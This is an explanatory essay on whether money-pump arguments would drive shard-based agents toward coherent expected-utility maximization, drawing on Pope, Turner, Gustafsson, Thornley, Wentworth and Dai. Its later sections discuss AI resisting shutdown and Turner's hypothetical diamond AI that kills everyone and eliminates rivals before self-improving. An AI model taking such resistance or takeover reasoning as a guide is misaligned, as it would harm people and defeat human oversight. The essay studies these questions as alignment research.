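# Would money-pump pressure push shard-based agents toward coherent utility maximization?

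## Shard theory and the money-pump objection

Shard theory is an account of how a learning system comes to have values. AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in their 2022 essay *The shard theory of human values*. The essay is mainly about people, though Pope also means the theory to cover artificial neural networks. According to the theory, an agent that learns from reward develops many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than one goal that it pursues everywhere. Each shard is strong in some situations and weak or absent in others.

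Critics think that if a shard-based agent's preferences depend on the situation, someone who controls the situation might trade with it until it owns less than it started with. A capable agent would presumably notice this, and the critics expect it to rebuild itself as an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that scores every outcome on one fixed scale and picks the action with the highest average score. If they are right, shards are an early stage in an intelligent agent's development and a poor guide to its mature form.

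### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner's running example is a baby who drinks juice. They assume that her brain has a hardwired circuit that produces reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. One day she happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it, and the circuit fires. Her brain then strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which makes them more likely to run again in similar situations. Reinforcement learning researchers call this process credit assignment. After enough sips, she reflexively reaches for a juice pouch when it is in the middle of her visual field, but this reflex doesn't help her get juice that is behind her.

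That changes once she has a world model, a learned picture of her surroundings that includes things she can't currently see. Suppose her world model includes the juice behind her, and she happens to turn around. She sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex, and she drinks. Credit assignment strengthens the turning along with the grabbing, so the belief that there is juice behind her becomes linked to turning around. Over many repetitions, the reflex grows into a set of influences, some of them sophisticated, that steer her toward juice through multi-step plans. This set is the juice-shard. In general, a shard is a set of learned, context-activated influences on decisions that grew out of similar past reinforcement.

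The same account is meant to explain more complex values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice of the essay from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a social example. When someone sees a friend smile, their reward circuitry activates and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, which produces a friendship-shard.

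Pope and Turner deny that a shard formed by reward must aim at reward. The computations that ran before the baby's reward were about juice, so credit assignment had no computations about her sugar circuit to strengthen. An adult with a juice-shard therefore has no special attraction to a wire that stimulates the circuit directly. The shard weighs against the wire, since a person with one would probably drink less juice. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Pope described reward as the chisel that shapes a system's values rather than the thing the system values.

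### Bidding, and what counts as a context

The baby has other shards too, and she can't turn toward the juice and toward a friendly adult at the same time, so she has to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner use the metaphor of bidding for this process. They mean that when the juice-shard is active, it bids for the kinds of plans that used to lead to juice by raising their probability, and it may bid against plans without juice by lowering theirs. This requires neither a central decision-maker nor shards that have opinions.

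The context that activates a shard includes all the internal inputs that determine how strongly the shard is active, including thoughts as well as perceptions. On AXRP, Pope gives the example of a shard that activates when a person notices they are thinking rudely and steers their next thoughts toward kinder ones. This matters for the money-pump objection because an agent that examines its own decision-making puts itself in a new context, which activates its own set of shards.

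With these pieces in place, Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decision-making. They contrast this with a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number, in two ways:

- Values bid, while a utility function grades. A utility function takes an outcome and returns a score. A value pushes on the process that produces and selects plans.
- Values vary with context, while a utility function does not. It returns the same score for the same outcome, whatever the agent happens to be looking at or thinking about.

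The second contrast needs some care, because utility maximizers can also respond to circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before an outing. The bathing suit is worth more if the outing is to the beach. A fixed utility function can represent this, since having a bathing suit at the beach and having one at the tennis courts are different outcomes and can have different utilities. Pope and Turner make the stronger claim that the weight of the same outcome depends on which shards are active.

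Filan raised the example of people who hide Oreos from themselves to stay healthy. Pope replied that a person with one fixed utility for eating Oreos and another for fitness would strike the best balance between them and have no reason to hide anything. Hiding the cookies makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates an otherwise dormant shard, and if the shards active in a calmer moment favor futures in which that never happens. The person in this example clearly has preferences that depend on what is in view, and she knows this and acts on it. The example doesn't prove that shards exist, since plenty of other theories of self-control also predict that people will hide cookies.

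### Expected utility

The critics' alternative has an exact definition. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over every possible outcome o, of the probability of that outcome given the act times its utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. An expected-utility maximizer takes the umbrella, because taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the three outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. A utility function therefore has to encode the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order,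 because the gaps determine which risks are worth taking.

Why should anyone choose this way? The best-known answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles and rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
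- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and some third thing to a coin flip between B and that same thing.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as B.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Some of these axioms are easier to defend than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness, because rationality constrains only the judgments an agent actually has.

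The theorem is also about how an agent's preferences look from outside. Several philosophers have pointed out that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences without existing inside the agent. So an agent could in principle still choose through bidding among shards while its choices fit a utility function. Critics of shard theory don't always make clear whether they predict a change in the agent's internal workings or only in its behavior.

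### The money pump

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that agents who break them can lose things for no reason. Take an agent who violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It currently owns A. A trader offers swaps at a penny each, and every swap gets the agent something it prefers to what it has:

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
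| 1 | A | C | 1 cent |
| 2 | C | B | 2 cents |
| 3 | B | A | 3 cents |

The agent owns A again and is three cents poorer, and the trader can start over. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. The amount need not be a penny, but if the agent prefers C to A, it should be willing to give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to switch.

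An obvious reply is that an agent who can predict the later trades will stop partway through. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson agrees in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that foresight defeats the standard pump, but he describes a different pump that works on agents with foresight. The agent starts with A, and the trader asks for a penny to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses again, he will offer C in exchange for A. The agent reasons backward from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. At the offer before that, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and it would take B. So at the start it is choosing between B and A minus a penny, and it pays because it prefers A to B by more than a penny. Refusing all three times would let it keep A for free, but given its preferences, it would accept B if it refused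 to pay.

In both pumps the agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better by the agent's own standards. A strategy can be dominated without a cycle as blatant as the one above. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She never had to state a circular preference, but she finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of three apples, because she gave four apples for each orange and got back only two for one and three for the other.

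Alice is the more natural model for a shard agent, whose exchange rate between two goods could change with context. The match is imperfect because Gustafsson holds his agent's preferences constant throughout each pump, while a central claim of shard theory is that preferences change. It takes some work to establish whether the argument still holds when they do.

### The objection in five premises

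The general form of the argument is older than shard theory. Steve Omohundro gave a version of it in a talk on the basic drives of AI systems, which he published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009): an agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximizer is open to exploitation, by which he means losing resources with no compensating benefit according to its own values. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the line of thought that runs from such considerations to the conclusion that advanced AI will consistently do whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Applied to shards, the argument needs five premises:

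1. A shard agent's preferences shift with context.
2. These shifts lead it into dominated strategies.
3. A sufficiently capable agent notices this.
4. It is able to change how it makes decisions.
5. The change it would choose is to adopt a single utility function and maximize its expected value.

A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, stated the objection bluntly. DragonGod uses "strong coherence" to mean decision-making that is well described as maximizing one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod speculates, with avowedly low confidence, that general intelligences don't naturally take this form, and asks people who expect strong coherence to explain why animals, humans and sophisticated machine learning systems don't show it. In reply, the commenter imagined a shard agent, trained to some minimal level of superintelligence,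 that looks at itself and sees a mess of context-dependent influences. The commenter saw no reason why the agent wouldn't refine the mess into something more like a utility function, since it would then get more of what it wants.

This answer depends mainly on the ability to self-modify. The commenter argues that animals are no counterexample because they can't rewrite themselves. That is a decent reply to DragonGod's challenge, but it also means that no existing animal is evidence for the prediction. Someone in the thread accused the commenter of assuming the conclusion, since the commenter hadn't shown that an agent with malleable values would want to give itself fixed ones.

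The same commenter conceded that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent, so future superintelligences will presumably be exploitable by some ideal being with unlimited resources. But the commenter argued that this makes no difference to humans, who are not such beings and would still face something far more coherent than themselves. A defender of shard theory therefore has to explain why agents would stop becoming more coherent early enough to matter to humans, and can't rely only on the fact that no agent can maximize expected utility perfectly.

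Still, the argument doesn't show that an agent that fixes a particular mistake will go on to adopt a utility function. Yudkowsky notes that three pizza toppings have at least six consistent orderings, and that any of them would stop someone from paying to go in circles. The money pump gives the agent a reason to remove the cycle, but doesn't determine which ordering replaces it. Making preferences over pizza consistent also falls far short of maximizing a single function over all states of the world.

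Shard theorists accept that learned agents are coherent to some degree. In their 2022 essay, Pope and Turner consider a baby who turns toward the juice, then back toward the adult, then toward the juice again, without end. They expect learning to penalize this dithering until it mostly disappears, which is part of why the shards' bids have to result in one workable plan. So both sides expect some pressure toward coherence, and they disagree about how far it goes. The baby stops dithering through ordinary reinforcement, without inspecting her own mind. The critics go much further and predict that an agent will find its remaining inconsistencies by reflection, including ones that have never harmed it, and remove them all at once.

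## When shifting preferences can be exploited

Pope and Turner's essay gives an example of a preference that reverses with context. A year ahead, a person prefers $505 on day 366 to $500 on day 365, but when day 365 arrives, she prefers the $500. The example is a fair test of the objection's first two premises, that a shard agent's preferences shift and that the shifts lead it into dominated strategies.

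Suppose she starts with a claim to the $500, and whenever she wants to swap, the swap is worth at least $1 to her. A trader who visits her twice can collect $2:

| Day | What she prefers that day | Trade | What she then has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $505 on day 366 | Pays $1 to swap the earlier claim for the later one | $505 on day 366, less $1 |
| 365 | $500 now | Pays $1 to swap back | $500 on day 365, less $2 |

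Her preferences about waiting differ between the two days, but on both days she prefers $500 to $500 less $2. The strategy is therefore dominated on either day's preferences, even though her preferences were never circular at any one time.

### Foresight, locks and avoidance

She loses the $2 because she treats each trade as if it were the only one. Gustafsson argues that a convincing money pump must work on an agent who knows the whole set-up in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. With that knowledge, she can predict on day 0 that she will swap back on day 365. If she paid for the first swap, she would end up with $500 less $2, so she refuses and keeps the $500.

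A lock would serve her day-0 preference better. If she can make the later claim impossible to trade, at no cost, she can pay the trader his first dollar and receive the $505. If her preference reverses because a shard activates when cash is within reach, she can also arrange to be out when the trader calls, much as people hide Oreos from themselves. None of these repairs gives her a new utility function. She still prefers to wait when the money is far off and to take the $500 when it is close.

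But foresight doesn't always protect her. Suppose she starts with the $505 claim instead. On day 0 the trader tells her that on day 365 he will offer her $500 in cash for the claim, unless she pays him 50 cents now. She knows that she would accept the offer, and on day 0 she would pay at least $1 to prevent that, so she pays the 50 cents. She could have kept the claim for free by refusing him both times. This is the same trick as Gustafsson's upfront pump, and the threat is credible because the trader would profit from paying $500 for a claim that pays $505 a day later. A free lock would protect her, but if the lock costs 50 cents, she is no better off than if she had paid the trader.

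Gustafsson doesn't accept locks as a defense of the original preferences. His decision problems don't include the option to bind oneself, and if they did, it could be too expensive to use. That is reasonable given his aim of establishing which preferences are rational. He explicitly says that he is not defending money pumps as effective ways to exploit people, and he counts it as a success for his argument if someone has to revise her preferences to escape. The critics of shard theory are predicting what capable agents will do, so they also need to show how often such an agent would meet a well-informed trader with no cheap lock available, which the money-pump argument doesn't establish.

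His argument is also hard to apply to preferences that change. Gustafsson considers an analogy between a person's earlier and later selves and the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two rational players can reach a result that both like less than another they could have reached together. He answers that the players reach the worse result because they want different things, while the earlier and later selves in his pumps all want the same thing and should be able to coordinate. That answer doesn't work here, because the person on day 0 and the person on day 365 do want different things. Her loss looks a lot like a failure of cooperation between two people. Two such people have a reason to make a deal, but they can make one without coming to share the same tastes.

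### What counts as the same outcome

Someone could also deny that she made a mistake. Perhaps $500 with the cash in view is a different outcome from $500 a year away. If so, one fixed utility function can rank each pair the way she does, and the $2 is then the price of two swaps she wanted. Grace gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped him, since he may have wanted to be in Paris for a bit.

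But this defense works for any behavior. Grace attributes to the AI researcher Rohin Shah an argument based on this point, with the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else. If the critics allow descriptions this detailed, their claim that a mature shard agent will maximize expected utility doesn't rule out any behavior.

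Gustafsson therefore restricts how finely one may describe outcomes. Two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This rule still allows some context to count as part of an outcome. He discusses a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than hand it to one of them. Getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes, because she may rationally care about the difference. But he thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having stuck to a plan or having avoided a money pump. Even if he is right, a learned agent might care about these things, because past reinforcement could have given it a shard for keeping to its plans.

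Grace answers Shah by looking at what is going on inside the agent. She imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. It isn't incoherent, so it has no internal reason to change. A trader could sell it a red ball every Tuesday and buy the ball back every Wednesday, and the creature could regard the five blue balls it loses as the cost of having a red one on Tuesday. She contrasts it with a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones, and she expects that creature to settle on a single rate, such as twelve.

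One way to tell which of these a shard agent resembles is whether, in one context, it endorses the choices it will make in another. On Monday, the Tuesday creature can approve of paying fifteen the next day. The person with the $500 claim can't approve of her later choice, because on day 0 she wants to wait when day 365 comes, and by then she no longer will. So the critics need to show that a shard agent's preferences in different contexts conflict over the same choice, as hers do, and not only that its preferences depend on context.

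### Preferences with gaps

Some preferences that depend on circumstances can't be exploited. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, describes an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, mushroom or anchovy. It won't trade one for the other, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades that loses it money.

This agent violates completeness, and philosophers call its lack of preference between the two toppings a preferential gap. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates gaps with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, but you might well remain undecided. A shard agent could plausibly have many gaps, since two shards might favor different options with neither reliably determining the choice.

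An agent with gaps in its preferences can also be money-pumped. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A-plus) to the egg alone (A), and has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. It could swap A-plus for B and then B for A, losing a dollar for nothing. In another version, which Thornley calls a single-sweetening money pump, the agent loses out by refusing a trade. It starts with A, and if it accepts B, it will get the chance to exchange B for A-plus. An agent that trades only for things it strictly prefers will turn down B and miss the free dollar.

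Gustafsson concedes that the losing swaps from A-plus to B to A are not much use to an exploiter, because the agent might stop at B. He has a stronger pump, in which the agent starts with the egg and knows that up to four offers are coming:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Egg, less $1 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, less $2 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Offer 4 |
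| 4 | Album, less $1 | Keeps the egg |

The agent reasons backward from the last offer. At offer 4 it has no preference, so it might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks ending with the album less $1 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the album, so a cautious agent accepts. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again it might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks ending with the egg less $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1. So the agent accepts offer 1 and pays $1, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

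The argument assumes that at each offer the agent considers only what it can still get. Thornley proposes that the agent also consider what it has already turned down, and never settle for an option worse than one of those. An agent with this policy won't take the album less $1 after refusing the album, or the egg less $2 after refusing the egg less $1, so it can safely refuse the first offer. Thornley also shows that, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, the policy only breaks ties and never requires the agent to act against a strict preference.

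Gustafsson considers a similar rule and doubts that rationality could require it, since he sees nothing irrational about deviating from a plan you don't prefer. But a defender of shard theory doesn't need rationality to require the rule. If a capable agent can follow it without making itself worse off, the gaps in its preferences don't have to lead to losses.

### Would the agent complete its preferences anyway?

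Four years before *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth had argued that agents with incomplete preferences needn't follow dominated strategies. He and Lorell now argue that such agents can do better by their own standards if they fill in the gaps. Their example is a pair of people, John and David, who must share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
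| --- | --- | --- |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could agree in advance to drop these two vetoes, which would give the pair a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

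Whether David should sign depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose the last offer is to swap mushroom for anchovy 20% of the time and anchovy for pepperoni 60% of the time. With the vetoes, these cases contribute 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.0 to David's expected utility. If he and John both waive their vetoes, that falls to 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.8. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. If John always waives his veto and David waives his with probability one third, the chance of anchovy stays at 60%, while the 20% chance of mushroom becomes a 20% chance of pepperoni. David's expected utility from these cases is then 2.2, and John's rises from 1.0 to 1.2. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, and that the contracting stops only when the pair acts as a single utility maximizer.

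They list several weaknesses in their own argument. Oddly, John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. If the two expect different offers, they may not both want any one contract, although they might be able to bet with each other. The contract may also have to be a policy that responds to new information, because the value of holding a topping depends on which trades are still to come.

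Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown had prompted the post. He replied that the argument depends on the shortsighted veto rule. If John and David can see that pepperoni will follow anchovy, they can accept the anchovy without any contract, because they would be choosing between whole sequences of trades. If they can't see it, they will miss the pepperoni but won't know they missed anything, so they will have no reason to change. He compared this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to you, would have won.

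That leaves the case where a farsighted designer or training process shapes a shortsighted agent. Thornley accepts that completing the agent's preferences can help there, but only if some money pumps are more likely than others. Suppose choosing A leads to a dominated result in one pump, choosing B does in another, and each pump has a 50% chance of occurring. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a dominated result is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Giving the agent a fixed preference between A and B therefore doesn't lower its risk.

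Wentworth objected that real agents can look ahead but don't know which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain future trade as a gamble and apply the same rule to gambles. Another commenter objected that taking B, and upgrading to A-plus if the chance comes, never turns out worse than keeping A and sometimes turns out better. Thornley denied that this makes keeping A a mistake. Someone torn between careers in accounting and music can reasonably stay torn when the music option comes with a small chance of an accounting job that pays a dollar more.

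Another worry is that the policy itself fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences, since each refusal rules out some later choices. Thornley agreed that this could eventually happen, perhaps after a very long time. He also called it a serious limitation that an agent with gaps seems to have no reason to preserve them. Even if money pumps don't push the agent toward completeness, it may not resist some other influence that does.

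He made a fairly modest claim on the question that matters most for shard theory. He thought that people trying to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximizer. But he disputed that a powerful agent that started out differently would later turn itself into one because of money pumps. Critics make that claim about shard agents, and I think his reply is better supported, at least for agents that can foresee their trades.

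### Shards as subagents

John and David are full agents with their own beliefs and utility functions, and both are present when they sign. Pope and Turner say that shards are not full subagents. In the discussion of their essay, one of them guessed that even the most advanced shards won't have private world models they can consult separately from the rest of the mind, but admitted knowing little about how advanced shards behave. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people weigh options by retrieving memories from physically separate networks. On this view, the memory that licking the juice tasted sweet would be both a tiny world model and part of a shard.

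The pizza model fits best when two shards are active together and neither can outbid the other, and it fits badly when one is dormant. On day 0, the shard that will want the $500 is inactive, so it can't veto a lock or agree to one. Wentworth and Lorell also hold John's and David's tastes fixed, so their contract fills gaps in stable preferences but doesn't deal with a preference that reverses. Some readers take the subagents as only a way to describe an agent's choices, in which case the model can be accurate even if no shard agrees to a contract.

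### From a loss to a reason to change

Grace argues that if a shard agent loses things to its own inconsistency, this produces a real force toward coherence. Grace gives the example of Assistant-Bot, which might be subject to this force. It agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for roughly what it could have had for $5. If it cares about money and gym access but weighs them differently in each comparison, its preference for money gives it a reason to change its policy.

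Pressure toward coherence can also come from outside the agent. There are reasons for designers and selection processes to favor coherent agents, and coherent agents may outcompete the others. Grace expects the result to look like the original agent with less internal conflict, and to be more goal-directed, because working both for and against the same thing wastes effort. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure is. She notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, but that computers have quickly done other things that took evolution that long.

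Grace also says in a note that it isn't clear to her that an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights. Elsewhere she gives the example of a creature that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. It would swap $1 for an apple and an apple for $2, so it implicitly values $1 and $2 equally, and by the same reasoning it soon values every quantity of apples and money equally. Such a creature can judge that becoming more coherent would be an improvement, but it can equally judge that becoming less coherent would be one. Grace observes that people seem to grow more coherent over time, and asks for an explanation that would also apply to very different minds.

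A shard agent may partly escape this problem if only one ranking is in force at a time. The person with the $500 claim has one clear ranking on day 0 and another on day 365, and losing $2 is bad under both. She therefore has a reason to avoid the loss whenever she thinks about it. If she also decides to make her preferences permanent, the result depends on when she decides. On day 0 she would make herself patient, and on day 365 she would make herself someone who takes the cash.

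## Why shards might agree on a utility function, and whose values it would hold

The best case for convergence is that a shard agent's own shards could interfere with each other and make it lose things even when no one is trading with it. Turner makes this argument himself, although he co-wrote the essay that the critics are attacking. Thornley's reply on incomplete preferences concerns a different case, that of agents that can foresee the trades on offer.

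### The values handshake

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tells a story about how simple training methods could produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. The trainers reward the AI for approaching diamonds, then put a diamond at the end of harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated chess games. The AI develops a strong diamond-shard made of smaller shards for acquiring diamonds, producing them, being near them and looking at them. It also has shards for power, reward and games, and a weak one for human approval.

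Turner argues that such an AI would notice its own inconsistencies because learning to predict what it will observe requires predicting what it will do. Someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby, but doesn't know this about herself, will wrongly predict that she'll walk past a bag on her way out without eating any. Turner therefore expects the AI to learn roughly which shards influence which decisions.

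Suppose the AI is near some diamonds and briefly has the chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. The nearby diamonds activate the shard for looking at diamonds, so the AI goes to look at them and misses the chance. If it had acquired the 100 first, it could still have looked at the nearby ones afterward. Changing its policy would be a Pareto improvement, a change that serves at least one shard better and none worse. Turner calls the shards' agreement to adopt a more coherent policy a values handshake. In his story, the AI ends up with a single utility function that is active in every situation and reflectively stable, meaning the AI would choose to keep it after examining how it makes decisions.

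Like bidding, the handshake is a metaphor. The active shards simply bid for or against a plan to change the AI's own decision-making.

This example is easy, though, because the looking-shard only has to accept a short delay, and even that would be a loss if it strongly favored looking right now. The AI could also solve the problem with a rule to take brief opportunities first, which falls far short of a utility function. Turner's conclusion requires the AI to find and remove this kind of loss throughout its behavior.

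### What Turner granted to Dai

Turner made the argument again in 2024, in the comments on his post *Dreams of AI alignment*. In the post, he argues that suggestive words such as "reward" and "optimizer" mislead alignment researchers, and questions why people worry about "goal-directed optimizers" when they aren't sure what those are. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, replied that AIs more or less fitting that description seem inevitable in the long run, for reasons including competitive pressure and reflective stability. He knows of no other motivational structure that comes close to being reflectively stable, though he didn't rule out that one could be discovered.

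Turner agreed that people will build AIs that carry out certain tasks autonomously, but he didn't believe those AIs will have the specific internal structure that classic alignment theory describes. Dai then asked whether a shard agent wouldn't eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer anyway, either because its shards work out a compromise or because some coalition of them takes control.

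Turner answered that a wide range of shard-based minds will "equilibrate into EU optimizers". He imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog-shard sometimes makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it ends up with fewer diamonds and less time caring for dogs. Both shards would do better under a policy without the daydreaming. Turner expects the agent to adopt such a policy if it has enough time and enough ability to modify itself.

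### From a Pareto improvement to a weighted sum

Suppose that a policy of putting dogs first yields 6 dogs cared for and 2 diamonds, while a policy of putting diamonds first yields 2 dogs cared for and 6 diamonds. If the agent switches between the policies as its shards happen to activate, it wastes effort and gets 3 of each.

Neither policy is a Pareto improvement on switching, because each yields only 2 of something. But the agent could flip a fair coin at the start and stick to whichever policy comes up. On average it would get 4 dogs and 4 diamonds, which is better than switching on both counts. The table also scores each option by a weighted sum, with three different weights for dogs:

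| Policy | Dogs | Diamonds | Score, dogs 75% | Score, dogs 50% | Score, dogs 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs first | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Diamonds first | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Coin flip | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Switching | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Switching never scores highest, whatever the weights. With weight w on dogs, putting dogs first scores 2 + 4w and putting diamonds first scores 6 − 4w. At least one of these is always 4 or more, while switching always scores 3.

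This is a case of a general result. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available change would be a Pareto improvement on it. If the set of available outcomes is convex, meaning it includes every mixture of any two outcomes in it, each Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes some weighted sum of the shards' objectives. With two shards, the available outcomes form a region on a graph. At any Pareto-optimal point, you can draw a straight line that touches the region there and has the rest of the region on or below it. Its slope gives the weights.

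The coin matters because lotteries make the set convex. If the agent could choose only among the two fixed policies and switching, switching would be Pareto-optimal even though it wouldn't maximize any weighted sum. The coin flip also has to bind the agent. Once it lands on dogs, the agent can expect 2 diamonds instead of 3, and the gains may disappear if the diamond-shard can still disrupt the policy.

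The result doesn't determine how to divide the gains. Any lottery that puts dogs first with a probability between one quarter and three quarters leaves both shards with at least 3. The outcomes range from 5 dogs and 3 diamonds to 3 dogs and 5 diamonds. Equal weights don't select one of these lotteries, because they give them all a score of 4. If the edge of the region were curved, each division would have its own weights, but the agent would still have to choose which weights to use.

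The calculation also assumes that each shard has an objective that stays the same across contexts. A dog-shard that counts dogs the same way everywhere can compare 4 with 3. But a shard that pushes the agent toward a dog only when one is in view may not rank whole policies. It would have to be turned into an objective before it could be added to the others, and the Pareto argument doesn't include a way to do that.

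The agent also doesn't have to calculate a weighted sum. If it got into the habit of working on weekdays and seeing dogs on weekends, it might reach a Pareto-optimal outcome without representing any weights.

### Turner's qualifications and Dai's questions

Turner called his concession "a somewhat mild statement" because he sees a utility function as a yardstick that an agent makes to help it act on the values it already has. In his example, if the agent could foresee that a function would have it fill the universe with tiny dog-like and diamond-like squiggles, its shards would bid against adopting that function. The function it does adopt should therefore lead to fairly normal behavior, or at least not to anything that looked strange and bad to the shards in advance.

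He also expects the agent to become coherent mainly in situations it expects to meet, because it wouldn't spend much computation on a policy for bizarre situations that will probably never come up. Pope takes this point much further. Turner describes something closer to a rule of thumb that is nearly Pareto-optimal where it matters than to a complete ranking of all possible worlds.

Dai asked why the agent wouldn't go all the way. An explicit utility function that fully represented both shards would stop them from interfering with each other even in situations the agent hadn't foreseen, and would make it easier to merge with similar agents. He agreed that shards would reject a function with foreseeably absurd results, but raised three other problems:

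- The shards might choose a bad function by mistake, since individual shards aren't necessarily very smart or rational.
- The function might be fine for the AI and bad for humans, unless the AI's shards match human ones, including in their relative power.
- Competition might force AIs to become more like optimizers before they are ready, or to build other AIs that are more competitive but riskier.

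Turner left these questions unanswered in the thread. His earlier writing addresses only part of the first problem, since shards can't reject a utility function for results they fail to foresee. His diamond story illustrates the second, because the AI kills everyone on its way to a future that suits it well. Turner allows this because the goal of the exercise is only to get diamonds. The story avoids the third problem by having the AI remove its possible competitors before it takes its time over self-improvement. An AI with rivals might have to settle for a worse handshake.

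In an earlier discussion with Turner, Dai worried that human values might get only a small share of the universe, which he considered one possible form of existential catastrophe. Turner thought it would be much easier to give an AI some motivations that are good for humans than to make all of its motivations good. He may be right, but this helps humans only if those motivations still influence the AI after it settles on a utility function.

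### Which values survive reflection

In Turner's story, the shards active at the time make the handshake. The new policy centers on what matters to the most powerful and reflective of them, such as diamonds, time spent near diamonds, power and winning games. His list of examples doesn't include human approval. He isn't aiming for a pure diamond maximizer, because he thinks it would be extremely hard to get an agent that settles on optimizing one simple quantity.

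The alignment researcher Nate Soares objected that the result is very sensitive to how the AI resolves its internal conflicts. Many people could probably drop a nuclear bomb on a hundred thousand people but couldn't bring themselves to kill them one by one. Someone who reflects on this might decide to care about people who aren't in front of her, or might decide that the people in front of her matter no more than people in the abstract. Soares also described a person who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. Her enjoyment is stronger than her unease, but that doesn't prove she would side with it on reflection. He saw no argument in Turner's story that reflection would lead the AI to maximize diamonds in particular.

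Turner replied that he wasn't trying to build a maximizer, and that he saw a straightforward reason to expect plenty of diamonds. If the AI makes decisions mainly based on what leads to diamonds, its diamond-shard will bid against adopting a utility function that wouldn't produce any. He accepted that reflection is sensitive in some ways, and he wanted more serious work on it, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

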